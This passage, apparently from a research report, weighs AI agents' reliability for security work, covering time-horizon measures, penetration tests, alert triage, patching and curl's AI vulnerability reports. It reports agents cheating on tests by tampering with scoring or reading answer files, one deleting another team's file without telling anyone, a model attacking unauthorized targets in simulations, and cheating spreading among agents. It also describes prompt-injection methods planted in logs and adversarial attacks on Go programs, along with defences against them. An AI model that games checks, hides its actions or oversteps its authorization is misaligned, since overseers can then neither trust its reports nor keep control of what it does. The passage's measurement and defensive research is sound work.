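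Rabanser and colleagues also compared agents' results on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with their results on all 50. With the faulty tasks removed, agents looked more accurate and better calibrated, because a wrong answer key can count confident, correct answers as errors. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Faulty tasks can therefore explain some apparent overconfidence, but not the low consistency.

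Neither set of tasks involves security work, so applying the results to a SOC is an inference. The researchers used one agent design for each set, and other designs might behave differently. The safety scores come from an AI judge, which can make mistakes. The 26 τ-bench tasks give only 130 ordinary runs per model, far too few to detect a breach that happens once in 1,000 tasks. The study includes none of the models that lead the field in December 2026.

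### How long a task can be

METR measures reliability by how long a task can be before an agent is likely to fail. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

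METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the tasks by a factor of about 5.5. A curve of the same kind through those two points reaches 99% at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. The half-minute figure is only an extrapolation, but it suggests how much shorter tasks might have to be at the success rates that security work requires.

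At the task length of its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it consistently failed, and such failures are easier to manage than unpredictable ones. A company would still have to find out which tasks those are, and most buyers run each task fewer than the six times METR did.

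METR's earlier data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the ratio between them is still what it was for GPT-5, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about five hours at 80%.

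This growth makes the Princeton results less discouraging. If the new models' curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, the predicted chance of success on a 25-minute task rises from 80% to about 97%, so the failure rate falls from one in five to about one in 30. An organization that kept giving AI the same work would see reliability improve, though by less than the twelvefold growth in the horizon suggests. Failures would remain frequent if the organization gave each new model the longest tasks it could manage.

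The time horizon estimates are rough. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure because the test had few very long tasks.

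Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 METR tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

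METR's tasks are also tidier than most security work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with deciding whether an unusual login matters, no program can immediately check the answers to these two tasks, though they don't otherwise resemble triage.

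### Human reliability as the yardstick

Skilled people also fail at some tasks, so it can seem unfair to require 99% success from an AI agent. For most tasks, METR bases its estimate of human time only on successful attempts, so a task that half the people failed may look no harder than one that everybody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

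Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. If an agent and a good contractor each fail half of all day-long tasks, the agent's failure rate is no reason to prefer the contractor.

This is the right comparison for a company choosing between an agent and a person. But METR's testers are new to each task, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. A security analyst who has watched the same network for five years should do better. Familiarity with the work may help explain a result from Epoch AI, a research organization that tried six models on its own real tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

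Comparing AI agents with people also requires more than average success rates. The Princeton study reports reliability scores only for models, so it cannot show whether a person given the same request in five different wordings would be more consistent. People are probably inconsistent too, especially late in a shift. Until someone measures both in the same way, low consistency in AI agents is a reason for care but does not show that people would do better.

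### Agents that cheat

An agent can pass a test without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it makes an agent look more capable while making it less reliable. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was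 still using and did not report it. No attacker was involved, and a check of free disk space would have counted the job as a success.

Even the best rate means 80 cheats in 10,000 tasks. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled the one bad scenario would have a much bigger problem than the score suggests.

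The tracker tests everyday tasks, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) includes a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a benchmark by the security company Dreadnode, which tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by looking up published solutions online or reading answer files in the test's own software. The strictest warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the added instructions made four models cheat more. A high capability score on a security test may therefore be partly the result of unreliable behavior.

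Cheats are also hard to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting them. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The count is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

Tests of agents working alone may also underestimate how often they cheat in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a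 security team runs many agents on a shared case file, one agent's shortcut could therefore become common among them, even if a reviewer caught it the first time.

### Is reliability just capability by another name?

If models keep improving, separate measures of reliability might become unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for perfect models, but measuring consistency separately starts to become unnecessary well before that, because a very accurate agent has little room to be inconsistent. Average outcome consistency is always at least (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is overall accuracy. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so consistency can vary widely between models, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

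*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. By the Princeton formula, all three models were perfectly consistent on this task, and greater capability turned reliable failure into reliable success. Twelve successes are still not many, since a model that failed on 22% of attempts would have a 5% chance of producing the same record.

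Other evidence also favors the redundancy view. Calibration and compliance improved along with accuracy, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list.

At 99.9% accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.996, so consistency scores differ little between agents. An agent making 10,000 decisions a day would still get ten wrong. Ten errors involving the same hospital server could do much more harm than ten minor, scattered ones, but neither accuracy nor consistency measures how the errors are distributed. The measures of discrimination and harm therefore become more important as accuracy rises, and the measure of consistency becomes less important.

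Cheating rates also vary widely among recent models. Among models from November 2026, Gray Swan gives rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Differences in capability may explain some of this variation, but differences in training probably matter too. A buyer could not tell from capability alone which of these models to trust with unsupervised work.

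A more capable model can behave worse. In simulated security tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets without authorization more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is also better at breaking into networks, so its unauthorized attacks are more likely to succeed.

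## Tests of AI against human security professionals

Deciding whether to replace an analyst with an AI agent requires knowing how both perform on the same work, but few security researchers have compared them. The most realistic comparison took place on a university's working network. Later studies cover alert investigation and software repair, but most did not have people do the same tasks.

### A penetration test on a live network

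In a penetration test, hired testers try to break into an organization's systems and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes one on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, paid ten professionals $2,000 each for about ten hours' work and gave several AI agents the same job.

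The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model splits the job into tasks for other models, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One setup used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated among several supervising models from different developers and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work.

Each valid finding scored *D* + *E* + *W*, where *D* is how hard the weakness was to detect, *E* is how hard it was to exploit, and *W* is its severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. If a participant confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the score was *D* − 0.2*E* + *W*. A critical weakness with *D* = 2 and *E* = 5 earned 15 points with a working exploit and 9 without one.

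| Participant | Rank of 15 | Findings | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, and the other two had validity rates of 83% and 75%. In the study's full list of findings, the professionals submitted 71, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two ARTEMIS setups submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate.

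An agent could rank second with that record because wrong findings scored zero instead of losing points. The score measured how much a participant found, but not the time someone would need to check the reports. If each wrong finding had lost a participant five points, the value of a high-severity weakness, the better ARTEMIS setup would have dropped from second place to fourth.

Some of ARTEMIS's errors arose because it did not view pages in a browser as a person would. It reported that it had logged in to a system with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", the standard code for a page that has loaded successfully. The login had failed and the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once. For similar reasons, ARTEMIS missed a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical web page, which eight of the ten professionals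 found. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals breached. Their browsers refused to load the server's pages because its encryption was outdated, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that ignored the problem.

The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore detecting weaknesses, since it could usually exploit them once told where to look.

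The study also reports that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 price is for the GPT-5 setup, where 55% of findings were valid. The setup that came second cost $59 an hour. Each setup had only 11 findings, so chance could explain the difference in precision between them, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between ARTEMIS and the professionals.

A contest like this can show how skilled an agent is and what mistakes it commonly makes, but it shows very little about rare, severe failures, such as knocking a working server offline. No agent strayed outside the permitted systems, but only five agent setups produced any findings. Even if those were five independent trials of a single system, the chance of straying could still be as high as 45% per run, at 95% confidence. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it at any time.

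The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. However, the short time limit made it harder, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

### Newer agents

No one appears to have repeated the test on a live network with 2026 models. The closest substitute is a study of five web applications by the security firms NetSPI and Synack, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*. The firms compared 22 agent setups with 425 human assessments. No setup working alone consistently matched the human testers, who beat the best agents by 23 percentage points. Both firms sell penetration testing, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

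Hacking contests have produced similar results. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges faster on Hack The Box, a training platform, but the top human team solved more. AI has already beaten weaker opponents. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes a four-hour university contest in November 2025 in which an AI system solved 26 challenges and the best student team solved 24.

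AI agents are likely weak at carrying information from one stage of an attack to the next. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, open sessions and routes through the network between stages. For example, an agent might steal a password early on and then fail to use it on the machine it unlocks.

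A review that large will include many older models, and the gap may be closing. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the British institute's hardest simulated network. However, that test had no human competitors, and it measured only whether the model got through, not how many false claims the model would have put in a report.

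### Investigating alerts

False claims matter more in a security operations center (SOC), where analysts have to deal with every alert the system passes on. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigation agent at Amazon Web Services. They took 129 patterns from the company's records of past investigations and replayed them, with variations, in test accounts. This produced 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious. The staged attacks left the same kinds of traces in the logs as real ones.

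Averaged over ten runs, the agent caught 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

No analysts worked through the 794 cases, so the comparison is not a matched test. The human ranges come from unspecified "SOC operational data", and those analysts worked under time pressure on alerts that may have been easier or harder. The agent's own results are also inconsistent, because the false-alarm rates for the four attack types imply about 100 wrongly flagged cases, not 85. If 100 is correct, the agent dismissed 69% of false alarms, slightly below the human range instead of inside it.

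Attacks made up 60% of the benchmark, far more than in ordinary work. The table applies the reported rates to 10,000 alerts of which 1% are real attacks.

| Outcome | Agent | Analysts, from the cited ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 97 | 85–90 |
| Attacks missed | 3 | 10–15 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | about 2,600 | about 2,000–3,000 |

About 3.6% of the alerts the agent flags would be real, compared with 84% in the benchmark, because of the base-rate effect. The 3.6% estimate may be too low, since the testers designed the harmless cases to look suspicious and many everyday alerts would be easier to dismiss.

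Even at these rates, the agent could be a useful filter. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need about 830 hours to read all 10,000 alerts, but only about 230 hours to read the ones the agent flagged. The agent would miss three attacks, probably fewer than tired analysts would miss. But if the company let the agent lock accounts on its own, it would wrongly lock about 2,600.

The agent also did much worse than its averages suggest on alerts about malicious files, where it wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless cases. It could read only CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account. CloudTrail doesn't show what programs do inside a machine, so a better model would have the same problem unless it also had better logs.

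The agent also often reached the right verdict on limited evidence. Depending on the type of attack, it found 18% to 42% of the further facts that experts expected a thorough investigation to uncover. That may be enough for triage but not for containment, because a responder who doesn't know which other accounts an intruder has used will leave some of them open.

Nor does the benchmark measure damage: it counts a missed attack once, whether the attacker guessed one password or copied an entire database.

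### Patches that stop the crash but leave the flaw

Software repair offers better evidence about hidden errors because researchers can examine each patch in detail. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the largest early test, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results.

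The contest penalized inaccuracy only mildly. A system with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its points. Even so, the penalty dropped the security firm Theori from second place to third.

Simple breakdowns mattered more than the year of work teams had put into clever methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and running out of disk probably crippled two of the strongest entries. Team Atlanta's system stayed active throughout and won by 392.8 points to 219.4.

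To judge the patches, Zhang and colleagues also ran two general repair agents on the same flaws, using models from around the time of the contest. They checked by hand every patch that had passed the automatic tests. They found that 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from the other agent. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were wrong.

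Many of the bad patches only suppressed a symptom. For example, an agent might cap the number of repetitions in an endless loop instead of correcting the mistake that caused it. Others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

Good tests catch many of these errors. *PatchIsland* (2026) reviews a repair system that took part in the final. Only one of the system's 33 patches for planted flaws looked right but was wrong, compared with ten of its 14 patches for flaws the organizers had not planted. Only the planted flaws came with carefully designed tests of the program's normal behavior. Fourteen patches is a small sample, but flaws in everyday software often lack such tests too.

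*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with much stricter checks. Researchers usually judge a patch by running the one input that made the program crash. *PatchBench* also ran many related inputs that could trigger the same flaw, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests.

Shen and colleagues had to prevent agents from reproducing fixes from their training data. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' original ones. The researchers therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code.

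On the resulting 213 tasks, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases but produced a correct repair in only 59.2%. The next table shows results for four models run in the same agent framework, OpenHands. The last column is the difference between the previous two and represents patches that pass the usual check but fail the stricter ones.

| Model | Crash stopped | Correct repair | Hidden failure |
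|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly improved on GPT-5, although the usual check barely shows the difference. But it left more hidden failures than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repaired far fewer flaws, because Gemini often failed to stop the crash and a maintainer would see that immediately. A more capable agent can therefore leave more errors that reviewers could miss, at least until it gets most repairs right.

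An AI agent stopped a crash in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, without fully fixing the flaw behind it. mruby's compiler used the wrong number when deciding whether to pack a function's inputs into a list, so another part of mruby looked for a list that wasn't there and read the wrong area of memory. The agent only added a check where the program crashed. Similar functions could still read the wrong memory, and in some cases the program kept running with the wrong inputs and gave no error. In another task, an agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a tool for analyzing network traffic, by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections. A security team using that version would have lost those details.

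Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, so agents should do better than 59% on simpler ones. However, a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the flaw in place. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only to 61.5%.

Human developers also write bad patches, and Shen and colleagues discarded some tasks because the original security fix had missed the cause. But they did not ask professionals to repair the same 213 flaws, so the study cannot show whether AI patches are worse than human ones. It does show that stopping a crash is poor evidence that a patch has fixed the underlying flaw. Maintainers also have no correct version to compare a patch with, so the strictest of these checks is only available in research.

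### Open-source maintainers and AI flaw reports

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Volunteers and companies report possible vulnerabilities to the project, and its small team has to judge each report. The project's records show how the errors in AI reports changed within a year.

In 2025, many of the AI vulnerability reports sent to curl were worthless. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one about a flaw in a nonexistent function. The AI had also made up the crash and the debugging session offered as proof. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reports on February 1, 2026. In a talk that month, however, he said that AI tools could find flaws that other tools had missed, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

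The reports soon improved. By April, the project was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before AI reports became common (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI in some way, and most were accurate, though much too long. Many included working code that triggered the problem.

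The remaining weakness is judgment about what matters. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received on November 5 from a free scanning service run by Anthropic. The curl team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 11% correctly identified a vulnerability and 91% identified something worth fixing, so a claim about its accuracy means little without a definition of success. The curl team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure.

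The completely wrong report was potentially the most harmful. Its suggested patch would have replaced safe code with code containing the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers noticed the error, but a system that applied its own patches automatically would have introduced the vulnerability.

Stenberg points out that human reporters are also bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities. The comparison is fair, but people rarely send 45 weak reports in one email.

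False negatives are harder to notice than false positives. On August 24, Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), a system from the security company AISLE produced 29 reports within days, and six of its findings became officially catalogued vulnerabilities. An organization that had taken the two empty lists as proof of safety would have missed those six. AISLE is advertising its own product, but Stenberg's public posts support the sequence of events.

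The improvement in quality has made the maintainers' work harder. They could dismiss a fabricated report fairly quickly, but each current report takes hours to days of work, according to Stenberg's slides. In May, he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*. By late October, his newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) described a stretch with about ten a day. At two hours each, ten reports would take 20 hours of work a day.

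Other projects have similar trouble. According to etn.se's *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Such duplicates waste time and suggest that an attacker with the same tools could find the flaw before the maintainers fix it.

Software projects usually keep vulnerability reports private until a fix is ready, but the backlog has already led curl to change this practice. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from October 26 the project would handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can now read the public reports too, including any that describe a serious flaw mistakenly rated as minor.

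## Tests with an attacker who looks for the weakest point

An error rate measured on ordinary cases does not predict how a system will perform when an attacker chooses the cases. Suppose a triage system wrongly dismisses one attack in a million when testers pick the attacks at random. If it always makes this error on log entries with a certain unusual combination of features, an attacker who knows the combination can use it every time, and the failure rate for that attacker is 100%. Finding the combination may take fewer than a million tries, because attack programs use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

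### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training other programs solely to beat it.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker with 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture.

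KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the second attacker still beat it almost every time.

| Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no lookahead) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

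KataGo had been available since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practiced with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, so a rule that passes low-confidence cases to a person would have triggered too late.

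### How far the defenses held

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a retrained version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and against two defenses of their own. For the first defense, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The 27% in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

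| Defended program | Positions examined per move | A new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defenses made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. The program with nine rounds of training rarely lost to attackers it had already played, but it did lose to new ones that formed the ring slightly differently. A person can easily teach a beginner to avoid every version of the ring. The 91% result came from a new trick that didn't involve rings, and training that attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

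*ResTNet* (2024) reports a partial remedy. A network combining both designs significantly lowered the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neither retraining nor existing defenses protected programs playing the video game StarCraft II once the attackers had retrained too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared an attacker who removes a program's most important options with removal at random. In a family of small poker games, the attacker's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Random testing would therefore have understated the danger more in the more complex game.

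### From the board to the network

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should have been an easy game for making AI robust. The programs play far better than any person, they train entirely by playing against an opponent, and each turn allows only a limited set of moves. Security tools have none of these advantages. For example, an email or log entry can contain almost any text.

But the attackers in Go had advantages that intruders usually lack. They could practice without limit against an exact copy of KataGo that never changed, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. An intruder often can't see whether a SOC has closed an alert, and each failed attempt may put the defenders on guard. These obstacles are smaller when the defender uses a widely sold model, because an attacker can buy access to the same model and practice privately. Attacks can also transfer to other systems. The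 ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained on.

The cause of the weakness may also be specific to games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only by playing against copies of itself, whereas language models learn mainly from text. The Go results therefore show that a program with superhuman average skill can have a blind spot that a weak player can exploit, but finding out how common such blind spots are in security tools requires testing those tools directly.

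### Spam filters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked text classifiers they had built from language models of many sizes. One was a spam filter, which is similar to a phishing detector. Every version was at least 98% accurate on ordinary email. The attack added ten short fragments of text to the end of a message and adjusted them step by step until the filter classified the message differently.

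An attacker with about a millionth of the computation used in the model's original training succeeded half the time against the undefended filters. After a little adversarial training, which is training on examples of successful attacks, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Further rounds brought this below 5% for every model size. But when the attacker put the text at the start of the message, no filter of any size resisted reliably. As in Go, the defense worked best against the attack used in training.

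The attack used the model's internal calculations, which an outsider can see only if the model is open. The result is also a poor guide to how malware detectors would perform, because an attacker can freely add words to an email but must keep a malicious program working while changing it.

### Alert-sorting agents that read the attacker's words

Web servers and firewalls record what visitors send them, so an intruder can write part of a log just by attacking. An AI agent that reads the log will also read the intruder's text, which makes prompt injection unusually easy in a security operations center (SOC).

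Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. For each test they generated 120 malicious and 80 harmless log entries and planted text in the malicious ones. They tried four kinds of text: open orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders disguised as encoded data. They asked the model to sort the entries, summarize them, or recommend a response.

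Neither open nor disguised instructions ever got the model to classify a malicious log entry as harmless. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defenses. Imitating the log's structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down. A monitor that only checked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

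Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defense cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so the table also shows the most successful of the four methods for each task.

| Defense | Average of all attacks and tasks | Best attack on sorting | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
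| None | 27% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Label log text as untrusted | 17% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Label it and filter suspicious words | 13% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Label it and allow only fixed answers | 12% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The last defense has the lowest average but does worse on triage than labels alone. With 120 malicious entries per test, the margin of error is up to nine percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between 17% and 22% but probably not the gap between 17% and 33%. A company that chose by the average could therefore pick the wrong defense for triage.

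An intruder who wants to stay hidden also has to fool the model more than once. If an intrusion leaves ten log entries and a trick has an independent 33% chance of working on each, all ten get through only about once in 65,000 attempts. The real chance is probably much higher, because a trick that works on one entry is likely to work again on a similar one.

These results come from one weak model on artificial logs. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published findings, which predicted that open orders would succeed 92% of the time in sorting, but the real rate was zero. Predictions from old results can evidently exaggerate a danger as well as miss a new one.

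At the 2026 RSAC security conference, two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods, described how they had handled the risk. According to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), they treated logs and support tickets as untrusted and let their AI assistant read but not act. With this restriction, a planted instruction can't directly shut down a server, but it can still lead to a misleading summary. Gupta and Mittal therefore also required the assistant to cite evidence for every claim.

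### Code reviewers and email assistants

Gray Swan worked with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes to run a much larger test of prompt injection, as a public contest with prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In the coding scenarios, the agents reviewed proposed changes or fixed bugs, and an attacker might try to get a dangerous change approved. In another scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant hide an urgent message. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply.

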